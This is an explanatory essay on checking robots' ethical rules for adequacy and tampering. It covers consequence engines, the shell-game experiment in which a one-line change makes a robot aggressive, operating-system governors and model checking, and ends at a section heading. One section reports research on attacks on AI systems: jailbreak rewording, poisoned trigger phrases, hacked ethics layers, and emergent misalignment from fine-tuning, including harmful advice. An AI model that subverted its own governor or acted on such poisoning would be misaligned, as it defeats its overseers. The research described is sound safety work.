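# Checking that a robot's ethical rules are adequate and that nobody has tampered with them

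## Robots with explicit ethical rules and the checks they need

A robot with explicit ethical rules has a statement of right and wrong in its software and checks its possible actions against that statement before it acts. Few robots work this way. A factory arm stops when a person steps in front of it because an engineer decided beforehand that it should, and its program never compares stopping with carrying on. Engineers can only make such decisions for situations they foresee, and foreseeing them gets harder as machines move into homes, hospitals and streets. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give this as the reason for putting ethical reasoning inside the machine, where it can deal with situations as they arise.

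Research on robots with explicit ethical rules belongs to the field of machine ethics and still happens mostly in laboratories. Winfield (2025), a roboticist at UWE Bristol who has built several such robots, wrote in talk slides that no real-world ethical robots existed and that none seemed likely for some years. Research continues, and FEAR, a workshop on formal ethical agents and robots, scheduled its third meeting for November 2026 in Manchester.

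A robot that checks its own actions against ethical rules still needs to be checked. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that a machine's motive for behaving well comes from its designers, its users and the regulators who keep order in society. All of them need evidence that the machine will do what they hope, but they seldom get much. According to Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, most published systems in machine ethics come with no evaluation or only an informal one, and very few come with a formal proof.

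### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The word "explicit" comes from the philosopher James Moor, who describes four kinds of ethical agent in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and limits the day's withdrawals, and a cockpit device warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and can work out a reasonable answer when two principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will; the standard example is a normal adult human.

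In short, Moor says that an explicit agent acts from ethics, while an implicit one only acts according to ethics. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) concedes that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

Researchers disagree about whether today's robots are explicit ethical agents. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield argues that his own robot is one, because it simulates the consequences of its possible next actions and uses ethical rules to choose among them. He adds that it is far from a full ethical agent, since it cannot help following its rules and cannot justify what it did. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (2018), would not call such a robot explicit. In their view, a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes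 and computes the best course is doing arithmetic, and is no more an ethical agent than a calculator is.

On one definition, a machine is an explicit ethical agent only if some theory of what counts as ethical predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory does, and nobody can guarantee that the machine will always comply. For example, if the maker of a robotic floor cleaner can prove that it will never push a toddler down a nearby staircase, the cleaner is an implicit agent, however clever its software.

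Under this definition, a complete proof that a robot behaves well would, oddly, reclassify it from explicit to implicit. Engineers who verify ethical robots use a weaker definition. For Dennis and Fisher, a system is explicitly ethical if it considers right and wrong when making decisions. They hold that because it cannot set its own standards of right and wrong, whoever develops or deploys it is responsible for checking its reasoning. The weaker definition is more useful here because it picks out robots whose rules are a distinct piece of software, which people can read, test and change.

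### How an ethical layer chooses an action

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, put the rules in a separate component, the ethical layer. An ordinary robot controller turns a goal ("deliver the package to room 221") into tasks, such as following a corridor, and those tasks into movements, such as raising an arm to the doorknob. The controller sends its intended behaviour to the ethical layer before carrying it out, and the layer can allow it, block it or impose another. Winfield calls a layer that simulates outcomes and ranks them a consequence engine.

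The experimenters tested the design with two small NAO humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The arena had two marked places, A and B, and the experimenters could declare either dangerous. One robot carried the ethical layer. The other had none and played the part of a human. The layer went through three steps about once a second.

1. Generate possible actions. The layer inferred from the direction of the human's gaze which place she was heading for and drew a straight line to it. It then listed five options for the robot: go to A, go to B, or go to one of three points along her path.
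2. Predict their outcomes. For each option the layer extended both walkers' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop there, because collision avoidance would halt them. Each option thus gave a pair of final positions.
3. Evaluate the outcomes against the rules. Each final position got a score between 0 and 1 that depended on its distance d, in metres, from the dangerous place: q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))). A walker who ended up on the dangerous spot scored about 0.08, and one who ended up half a metre away scored about 0.92.

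The rules were Isaac Asimov's three laws from science fiction: a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the other two. The program applied them by choosing which scores to count. If nobody had given an order and the human was out of danger (a score above 0.75), an option's total was the robot's score plus the human's. Otherwise, the total was the human's score alone. When the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2, the layer overrode the controller and sent the robot to the best option.

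Running the same code throughout, the robot avoided the dangerous place when it had no orders, walked there when ordered to, and intercepted a "human" heading there even when that meant delaying an order. The conditions were easy, since overhead cameras supplied everyone's position and the "human" walked in a straight line at about 3 centimetres a second, compared with the robot's 8.

Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and had each human walk towards a different dangerous place. Every time the experimenters varied the walking speeds, the robot went to the slower walker, who was further from danger. A sensible rescuer would go first to the person nearest to danger and then try to save the other. The robot's program added the two humans' scores and chose the single action with the highest sum, without evaluating plans to save one person and then the other. Vanderelst and Winfield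 write that they had not foreseen this behaviour and that it could be regarded as unethical.

They propose formal verification of the layer as the remedy, and they keep the layer separate from the controller partly so that engineers can examine it on its own. But the program had done exactly what its scoring rule specified, so a proof that it maximises the sum would have succeeded. To catch the fault, someone would have had to think of the requirement that the person nearest to danger comes first, and check the program against it.

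Some newer layers skip the simulation. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) presents a small language model trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model reads the description of a robot arm's task and produces a risk score. If the score is above a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task. On examples held back from training, the model classified 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases as acceptable, about a third. The threshold is explicit, but the ethics are in the model's learned weights, where nobody can read them as rules.

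### The questions a reader asked in 2016

Winfield (2016), in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, described an experiment in which changing one line of code made a helpful robot competitive or aggressive. He suggested that robots could authenticate their ethics by calling a secure server. The first reader to comment on the post thought this confused two separate questions, whether a robot had been hacked and whether its ethics were good. An aggressive robot of that kind sounded to the reader like a system that someone had turned against its design. If so, the check before action would only need to establish that nobody had hacked the system.

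The same reader also doubted that one could judge a robot's ethics apart from a setting. A robot that helps one player in a game of skill is helping to beat the other, so what counts as ethical may depend on a context with accepted rules. The reader ended by asking Winfield whether one would need to verify that the ethical rules are adequate "at design time and again later against the particular set of circumstances", and then verify the system's integrity before it acts.

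That sentence is the source of the two-stage scheme of assurance, one stage before deployment and one around the moment of action. It leaves out something that engineers spend much of their effort on, namely whether the program carries out its rules at all. With that added, there are four questions to put to any robot of this kind:

- Are the rules adequate, meaning that they give acceptable guidance, without gaps or contradictions, in the circumstances the robot will meet?
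- Does the software follow them?
- Do they fit the present circumstances?
- Is the system unaltered?

People can work on the first two before the robot leaves the workshop, but the other two come up again each time it acts. Two of Moor's examples show how an answer reached in the workshop can become wrong later, either because the world changes or because an outsider changes the machine. A program with the millennium bug compared dates correctly until 2000 and wrongly from then on, although nobody had touched it. A home computer caught a virus and started sending spam to large numbers of people.

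### Verification, validation and integrity in one robot

Vanderelst and Winfield borrow an example from the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, in which a robot reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot accepts her decision as long as the benefit of the dose and the harm of missing it are both below a set threshold. Otherwise it keeps reminding her. A health worker or a database supplies the figures for benefit and harm.

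NIST's *verification* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, from a reference work on systems engineering, gives the engineers' slogan for this as "The system was built right". For the reminder robot, verification means showing that the program compares both figures with the threshold and stops reminding when both fall below it. Validation is checking whether those were the right requirements. NIST's *validation* entry refers to the requirements for a specific intended use and to a stakeholder's true needs, and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* gives the slogan "The right system was built". Validating the robot would include asking whether a single threshold is the right way to treat a patient's refusal,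 since she may be refusing because she took the pill an hour ago.

People use "verify" and "validate" inconsistently. The 2016 reader wrote of verifying the adequacy of rules, which an engineer would call validating them. An official US definition, under NIST's *independent verification & validation (IV&V)*, reverses the engineer's usage, with "verify" for checking that the requirements are correct and "validate" for checking that the system implements them. It is safer to look at what someone checked, and against what, than to rely on the label.

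The two activities also produce different kinds of evidence, since verification can end in a mathematical proof, while validation usually ends in somebody's judgement. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, academic experts judged whether a care robot's social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules were clear, complete, correct and in line with the values at stake.

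People who judge whether ethical rules are adequate can miss problems that look trivial afterwards. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program that could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. It followed the principle of double effect, which among other conditions forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given burning lights a value of −1, for the resources they consume, and people's safety a value of +10. People needed light to escape a fire at night, so the lights were a means to their safety. Because the lights had a negative value, the principle made the evacuation impermissible, and the program did not start it. The program had applied the principle correctly, but its designers had not noticed that the principle and the values together would rule out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher doubt that stakeholders who signed off the same model would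 have noticed either.

Under NIST's definitions of *integrity*, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. Some of these definitions also count accidental damage as a loss of integrity. NIST defines *tampering* more narrowly, as an intentional, unauthorised act that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data. If a failing memory chip corrupts the reminder robot's threshold, the threshold has lost its integrity under the broader definitions, but nobody has tampered with it. A relative who breaks into the settings to stop the reminders has tampered with the robot.

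Two of the senses of authentication that NIST lists matter to this robot: assurance about the source and integrity of information, and confirmation of the identity of a user, process or device. When a nurse logs in to enter a new dose, the robot must confirm that she is a nurse. When a new rule file arrives over the network, the robot needs assurance of where the file came from, which NIST calls *Source authentication*. This check doesn't test whether a rule is sensible, so a foolish rule from the genuine manufacturer will pass it.

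The reminder robot can pass any one of the four checks while failing the other three. It passes only the integrity check if every file is exactly as the manufacturer approved it, but the rules make no provision for a patient who has already taken her pill, a programmer has reversed the comparison with the threshold, and the hospital uses the robot on a dementia ward, where a refusal may not express a settled decision. It passes only the adequacy check if its rules are excellent, but the code is still faulty, the ward is still wrong, and someone has tampered with the dosage figures. A robot with poor rules, faulty code and altered files can still work a morning that its rules happen to fit, if the only patient on its round takes every pill without argument.

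In the last case, an intruder raises the threshold in the rule file so far that the robot accepts every refusal, including one from a patient who will be in danger without her insulin. The rules are now inadequate, they do not fit the patient, and the system is no longer the one its makers approved. This case is the most awkward for anyone who relies on proof, because the program still applies the altered rule exactly, and a proof that it obeys whatever threshold the file contains remains valid.

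## How one changed line turns a helpful robot into a harmful one

Vanderelst and Winfield built a robot in which a tiny edit does this kind of damage while the rest of the program runs as before. Their paper *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, released in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2018, starts with a shell game in which a woman bets against a swindler on which cup hides the ball. Her robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups, so it points out the correct one and stops her if she is about to choose wrongly. To do this, Walter needs to know that she wants to win and that she tends to take its advice, and a robot working for the swindler could use the same knowledge.

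### The shell-game experiment

The laboratory version again used two NAO robots, with two marked spots on the floor in place of the cups. The spots served as buttons, and a robot "pressed" one by walking onto it. The experimenters told the assistant robot which button was correct. The other robot, which played the human, did not know this and walked towards whichever button the experimenters had picked for it.

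This time the assistant's ethical layer chose among five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up much as it had in the earlier experiment, but inferred the human's goal from the direction she was walking instead of her gaze. It also assumed that if the assistant pointed at a button, the human would drop her own choice and go there.

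The layer then scored each predicted position with the same curve as in the earlier experiment, q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t))). The constants were again β = 10 and t = 0.25, but d was now the predicted distance in metres from the wrong button. For example, a predicted position on the wrong button (d = 0) scores about 0.08, and one a metre away (d = 1) scores about 0.999.

So each action had two scores, q_human for the human and q_robot for the robot. A single line of code combined them into a total. As before, the layer imposed the action with the highest total if the totals differed enough. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions of that line and changed nothing else.

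| Robot | Total | When the human heads for the correct button | When the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q_human | Does nothing, and she presses it | Points at the correct button, and she changes course |
| Competitive | q_robot | Walks there itself and blocks her way | Walks to the correct button and leaves her to press the wrong one |
| Aggressive | −q_human | Points at the wrong button, and she changes course | Does nothing, and she presses it |

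Suppose the human is walking towards the wrong button. In this illustration, she scores 0.08 if the robot does nothing and 0.999 if it points at the correct button, a metre away, so the helpful robot points. The minus sign changes these totals to −0.08 and −0.999. Doing nothing now has the higher total, so the robot lets her lose. The competitive robot's total does not include her score.

The formula does not measure whether anyone presses the correct button. A human who stops half a metre from the wrong button and presses nothing scores 0.92, almost as much as a winner. Even the helpful robot's rule therefore only roughly matches its purpose.

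The paper plots three runs of each condition. The experimenters edited their own source code rather than breaking into the robot, and the "human" was a machine that went wherever the assistant pointed. The experiment shows that only a small edit separates the three robots, but it gives no evidence about how hard an outsider would find that edit, or how long a real person would go on trusting a robot that kept making her lose.

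### Who might change the line

Vanderelst and Winfield consider three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong outside the laboratory. One is that a dishonest manufacturer might build in a subtler version of their robot's harmful behaviour, to take money from naive or vulnerable users or to gain an edge in the market; they mention Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. They see no technical defence against this and rely instead on the manufacturer's fear of exposure and on standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. An integrity check would not help, because the manufacturer itself approved the harmful line.

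Adjustable settings are dangerous even if the manufacturer is honest. A user or support engineer could move the robot's behaviour outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose, especially if the rules are in a file that people can open and edit. Vanderelst and Winfield would remove such settings and hard-code the ethics into the program. But then nobody on the spot could correct a bad rule either, and their own earlier robot needed such a correction because it went first to the person further from danger.

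Hard-coding the rules does not stop an intruder who can rewrite the program, and Vanderelst and Winfield regard hacking as the most serious risk. They give the example of an attacker who turns a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons by altering their ethics settings. They suggest encrypting the rules or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server, but they doubt either would stop attackers who are prepared to steal the keys.

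### Are explicit rules "uniquely vulnerable"?

Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that hackers can attack any driverless car, but they claim that a car without explicit ethical rules would be far harder to turn into a weapon than one with them. They argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack" because their behaviour depends on a small number of rules. Their experiment did not test this claim, as it included no attacker and no robot without ethical rules for comparison.

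The claim is partly plausible. After breaking into a robot, an intruder still has to get it to do purposeful harm, and an ethical layer can make that much quicker. An intruder who adds the minus sign can use the layer's existing program for predicting where people will go and how they will react, whereas one who takes over a simple floor cleaner would have to write that program.

The word "uniquely" is harder to defend, because many newer robots carry out instructions in ordinary language and already have broad knowledge of the world. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe several attacks on such robots that need no ethical rules to work on:

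- Someone can simply instruct the robot to do something harmful, or keep rewording the request until it complies.
- Someone who poisons the data behind the robot's language model can plant an innocent-looking phrase that switches off its safe behaviour.
- If the robot depends on a model running in a data centre, someone who gets into the connection can send it motion commands, or edit a warning sign out of its camera images.

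This position paper does not measure how often these attacks succeed. But the first attack relies mostly on the robot's own skill and knowledge, as the shell game did. A robot that follows almost any command gives an attacker much the same advantage that the minus sign gave the experimenters.

Safety training can also serve the wrong purpose. *PACT* (2026) presents a method for training robot arms to respect physical safety constraints without a separate guard module, and warns of misuse under "adversarially chosen constraints". Such a system has no ethical layer to hack, but whoever chooses the constraints still decides what the arm will treat as safe.

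An intruder who breaks into a robot with a short explicit rule has less to do before causing harm than one who breaks into a simple robot with no model of people. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) discusses "governor modules", separate components that vet a system's actions, through Martha Wells's novels about a security robot that has hacked its own governor. Engineers deliberately keep real governors simple and separate so that people can analyse them, which is why the rule is short. The same simplicity makes the governor a single point of failure and an obvious target.

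It also makes an intrusion easier to see. Anyone who compared the helpful and aggressive versions of the shell-game program would find the one line that differed and could work out what the change did.

### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield's opinion of ethical robots has changed more than once. In an undated post, *Ethical robots: some technical and ethical challenges*, he describes his "slow conversion from sceptic to believer" and thanks his collaborator Michael Fisher for it. In August 2016, when he first wrote about the shell game, he still thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. He wrote that the answer was to make it impossible to hack a robot's ethics. In the 2016 version of their paper, Winfield and Vanderelst also supported ethical robots, but they added that engineering alone could not prevent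 their misuse and that legislation would have to.

By February 2018, Winfield had come to have very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. He explained in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that he considered the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics very great.

The 2016 and 2018 versions of the paper report the same robots, formula and three conditions, so he had no new experiment to support his doubts. The 2018 version adds the three risks and the claim about unique vulnerability. His doubts therefore depend heavily on an argument that nobody had tested.

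The doubts were also limited in scope. In a footnote to the 2018 post, Winfield insisted that engineers must still design every robot to minimise ethical harm, which in Moor's terms means building implicit ethical agents. He also continued research on explicit ones. Slocombe and Dennis describe a 2019 system by Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield in which the ethical governor makes the rest of the software search for more actions if it rates none of the proposed ones good enough.

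Whether engineers should give robots explicit ethical rules depends on how two kinds of harm compare. The rules give attackers something to subvert, but without them a robot can rely only on what its designers anticipated, even in situations they did not foresee. That was Dennis and Fisher's reason for wanting ethical reasoning inside the machine. Vanderelst and Winfield estimate neither harm, so their experiment cannot settle the question. The answer may well differ between a car, where one bad action can kill, and a robot that reminds people to take their pills.

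### Designs meant to resist a changed line

Another response is to keep explicit ethics but put the rules where an intruder cannot easily reach or bypass them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) made this case before the shell-game experiment, in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. They imagine a military robot whose excellent ethical controls run as ordinary high-level software. Terrorists steal the robot, remove the controls and use the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare such controls to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable with instructions from the internet and still drive the car.

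One proposal would require every robot's operating system to contain an "ethical substrate", a layer that separates all the higher-level software from the sensors and motors. Every planned action would have to pass through it. Ideally, it would also vet every change to the software, such as the installation of a new module.

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's demonstration, one module of a care robot obliges it to look after a poor patient's needs. Another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. According to its general knowledge, the robot must have money before it can give any, and the only other way to get it is to sell drugs, which is illegal. The designers have forbidden illegal acts. Both modules pass when a program checks them one at a time, but when the researchers gave all the statements to an automatic theorem prover together, it found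 the contradiction between the obligation and the prohibition.

This is a good argument for checking modules together, but it doesn't show that the check would stop an attacker. The check relies on descriptions of what each module does and what information it has, so a hostile module with a false description could pass. Putting the rules in the operating system makes the critical line harder to reach but doesn't remove it, since anyone who can replace the operating system can replace the substrate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also concede that their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, and that very few people are trained to formally verify such software.

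A reader of Winfield's 2016 post proposed moving part of the ethics out of the main computer. A separate processor, wired directly into the motor controls, would detect people nearby, predict the outcome of each pending motor command, and shut down the robot's moving parts if the outcome would harm someone. It would be one of several "ethical firewalls" that must all agree, at least roughly, before the robot acts. Changing a line in the software that sets the robot's goals would not disable the processor, because it runs outside that software.

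Such a processor might stop a hijacked car from driving at a pedestrian, but it would do little about the aggressive robot in the shell game. That robot harms either by pointing, which causes no physical injury, or by doing nothing, which a device that blocks motor commands cannot prevent. The reader anticipated the pointing and suggested a further check that predicts whether an action will deceive the human, which would need its own model of what she believes. The reader accepted that the ethical components might become more complex than the rest of the robot, because computing power costs little.

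Several checks are safer than one only if an attacker cannot defeat them all at once. If they share a camera, one false image can defeat every check, and if they take updates from the same server, an attacker may need only one stolen password to rewrite them all. Designers also have to decide what happens when the checks disagree. Slocombe and Dennis discuss robots with several governors that assess actions by different values, such as privacy, safety and dignity. Such a robot needs another component to resolve conflicts between the values, and an attacker who controlled that component might not need to change the governors.

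Marius Stücheli, commenting on the same post in 2018, suggested a way to make sabotage defeat itself. If the robot evaluated an action's ethics and effectiveness together, inverting the result would produce a robot with bad aims that was also bad at achieving them. Whether this works depends on how the robot combines the two scores. Suppose, for illustration, that an action gets an ethical score of +1 or −1 and an effectiveness score between 0 and 1, and that the robot adds the two. A clear gesture towards the wrong button totals −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and a feeble gesture towards it totals −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the totals, the clear gesture scores 0.1 and the feeble one 0.9, so the robot chooses the feeble one. It tries to mislead the human but does it badly, as Stücheli hoped.

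If the robot multiplies the scores instead, the clear gesture gets −0.9 and the feeble one −0.1, so the clear gesture scores higher after the change of sign. An attacker who inverts only the ethical score gets an effective harmful robot under either rule. Stücheli's idea might protect a robot against a crude edit or a typing mistake, but not against someone who has read the code.

### Does the result carry over to learned controllers?

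Many newer robots get their behaviour from trained neural networks, which contain no hand-written line for adding up scores. The software that trains a network does contain such lines, and one of them has gone wrong in much the way that Stücheli's idea is meant to guard against. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a project in which people rated a language model's text and the training program rewarded the model for high ratings. A change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model stayed fluent while it learned to write what the raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening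 it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

A trained network has no obvious line to edit, but an attacker can train it further on a small set of new examples, which engineers call fine-tuning. Teaching a model one bad habit this way can also make it behave badly elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many other models.

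The nearest learned counterpart to the minus sign is in work on reward models, which score the answers of other AI models during training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a reward model that had preferred the sound answer in all 799 test pairs and fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as better. Afterwards it preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs from seven other subjects, including law, careers and home safety. When they used financial advice for the fine-tuning instead, the figure was 97.3%. A model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers still usually preferred sound advice to harmful. On a general test of reward models, the models that had come to prefer harmful advice dropped only about five points from the original score of 83.8.

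This reversal would be hard to find by inspecting the model. A reward model of this kind scores an answer by combining its internal representation of the answer with a fixed set of scoring weights. Puri and Prakash found that fine-tuning hardly altered the scoring weights but changed the representations so that harmful answers scored higher than sound ones. The scoring weights correspond to the line in the shell game, and the representations to the numbers going into it.

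The reversal was weaker on open-ended questions far from the training material, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, the two altered reward models scored the harmful answer higher in only 16.9% and 36.9% of pairs. Ordinary language models that Puri and Prakash fine-tuned on the same examples shifted less than the reward models.

Robots that work from camera images often use vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on racially stereotyped remarks about photographs of faces. They asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures, and another AI model graded the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose from about 1 before fine-tuning to about 71 after. It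 rose to only 41 on questions without pictures, so a text-only safety test would have understated the damage. Further training on harmless examples reduced the problem but did not remove it. The study did not test a robot, and a model that gives offensive answers about pictures will not necessarily move a robot arm dangerously.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it by training a model on risky financial advice. The model seemed to recover after training on only 40 examples of good advice, but these answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths were matched. They conclude that both the damage and the repair are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

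Domingues and colleagues argue that most studies ask at most a few dozen questions and get results that shift with the choice of questions, AI judge and cut-off score. Their own test has 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and they applied it to eight models and thirteen sets of training data. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none of the effect, which is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning would produce it. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers could misbehave in different ways.

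So the result partly carries over to learned systems, where a narrow change can alter much of the behaviour while leaving abilities largely intact. But Vanderelst and Winfield could choose between a competitive robot and an aggressive one and know which they would get, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice has much less control over what else will change.

It is not yet clear whether inspectors could find the change inside the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five internal components most closely associated with the bad behaviour were in the same place in every fine-tuned model. If that holds widely, inspectors would at least know where to look first. But Rao and colleagues found that some of the internal signs earlier researchers had reported did not consistently accompany bad behaviour.

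The change can also be accidental. Domingues and colleagues cite several experiments in which emergent misalignment followed training on data that looked harmless or had nothing to do with the bad behaviour. A manufacturer could fine-tune a robot's model for a new household chore, approve the result and send it to every customer without noticing that the robot's behaviour had changed in other situations. Those robots would pass an integrity check because nobody had tampered with them. To find the fault, the manufacturer would have to retest the robot's behaviour well beyond the new chore.

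## Proving that the software follows its rules

Retesting a fine-tuned model only samples its behaviour, so it can miss a fault in a situation that nobody thought to try. If a robot's ethical layer is a small program with explicit rules, engineers can sometimes examine every decision it could make. They usually do this by model checking, in which a tool searches all possible executions of a system, or of a model of it, for one that violates a stated property.

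Researchers ran one consequence engine on physical robots and then rebuilt it for a model checker, so it is a good test of what this technique can establish. The two versions gave very different figures.

### The hole in the ground

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions. Its consequence engine simulates each one and gives the robot and the human each a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

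| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, a collision it would normally avoid.

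The experimenters tried this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Other e-pucks played the humans. These could not detect the hole, but they swerved around obstacles, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. With one "human" in the arena, the robot saved it in every run.

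The experimenters then added a second "human" that started as far from the hole as the first. In 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

In the runs where the robot saved neither "human", it had time to save one. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the videos showed the robot dithering. It set off towards one "human", detected the other's danger, changed course and arrived too late for either. The engine restarted its calculation each time, without committing the robot to its previous choice. The successful rescues depended a good deal on luck, since small differences in starting times and positions sometimes made one danger show up before the other. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because it thought ethicists should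 write it.

### Rebuilding the engine for a model checker

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield set out to prove that such an engine always takes the most ethical option. They couldn't check the e-puck's original engine because it was written in Python and their tool works on Java. The original engine also chose moves by a weighted sum of several quantities, including the distance to the goal and the danger to each party. So they wrote a new engine, closer to the simple scheme in the table.

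The new engine asks a simulator for the outcomes of every available action. It then needs two things from its designers: a severity score for each outcome, and an order of priority among those affected, which here puts humans before robots. For the party at the top of the list, call it h, the engine adds up the severities of what each action a would do to h:

total(a, h) = the sum of the severities of a's outcomes for h

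It keeps only the actions with the lowest total, then filters those in the same way for the next party on the list. If several actions remain at the end, the robot's ordinary controller picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the example above, the human's totals are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Only "ahead right" passes the first filter, so the robot's own scores make no difference. If the human had been standing somewhere safe and out of the way, all four actions would have passed with a total of 0, and the second filter would have removed any that endangered the robot.

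The order of priority is strict. Dennis and colleagues point out that their language therefore cannot express an exception, such as letting the robot move "too close" to a person to save itself from destruction.

The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder or AJPF, then works as follows.

1. The engineers write the property in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". AJPF also lets them refer to what the program believes, meaning the facts it has stored about the world.
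2. AJPF runs the program until something could happen in more than one way. For example, a human might step forward or stay put.
3. It follows one of the possibilities and tests the property in each state that the program reaches, until the program ends or arrives at a state that AJPF has already examined.
4. It goes back to the last point where the possibilities divided and follows another.
5. If the property fails, AJPF reports the sequence of events that led to the failure, which engineers call a counterexample. If it runs out of possibilities without finding one, it has proved the property for the system as modelled.

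The procedure finishes only if the number of states is finite. Two robots on a real floor can be in infinitely many positions, so the researchers replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid of squares.

### Why one simulated human kept falling in

The hole was in the centre of the grid, and the robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

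AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes one did. The researchers exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell in, but human 2 fell in with probability 0.71875.

The robot's first move caused this. A human had to take at least one step before the robot could detect any danger, so at the start the engine ranked all safe moves equally. It left the choice to the controller, which sent the robot to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. By the time she was about to fall, the robot could not reach her in a straight line without falling in first.

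Although human 2 usually fell in, the engine had ranked the actions as its designers intended at every step. When it chose the first move, no available action looked better for the humans than going to the corner, and when human 2 was on the brink, no available action could save her. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so its ranking could not account for the risk that a rescue from the corner would become impossible.

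AJPF did prove a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she never falls into the hole. Dennis and colleagues note that this might not have held for both humans, because the robot could have had to choose which one to rescue. That choice never arose because, whenever both humans stepped forward together, the hole happened to block the way to human 2, so the property did not require the robot to save her. They call this an artefact of the set-up.

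The grid was a poor guide to the physical robots. On the grid, at least one human always survived, and both survived 28.125% of the time. In the arena, at least one survived 58% of the time, and both survived 9% of the time. The physical robot's worst fault was dithering, which wastes time. This fault could not occur on the grid because the robot could reach any square in a single step.

### All 65,536 cases

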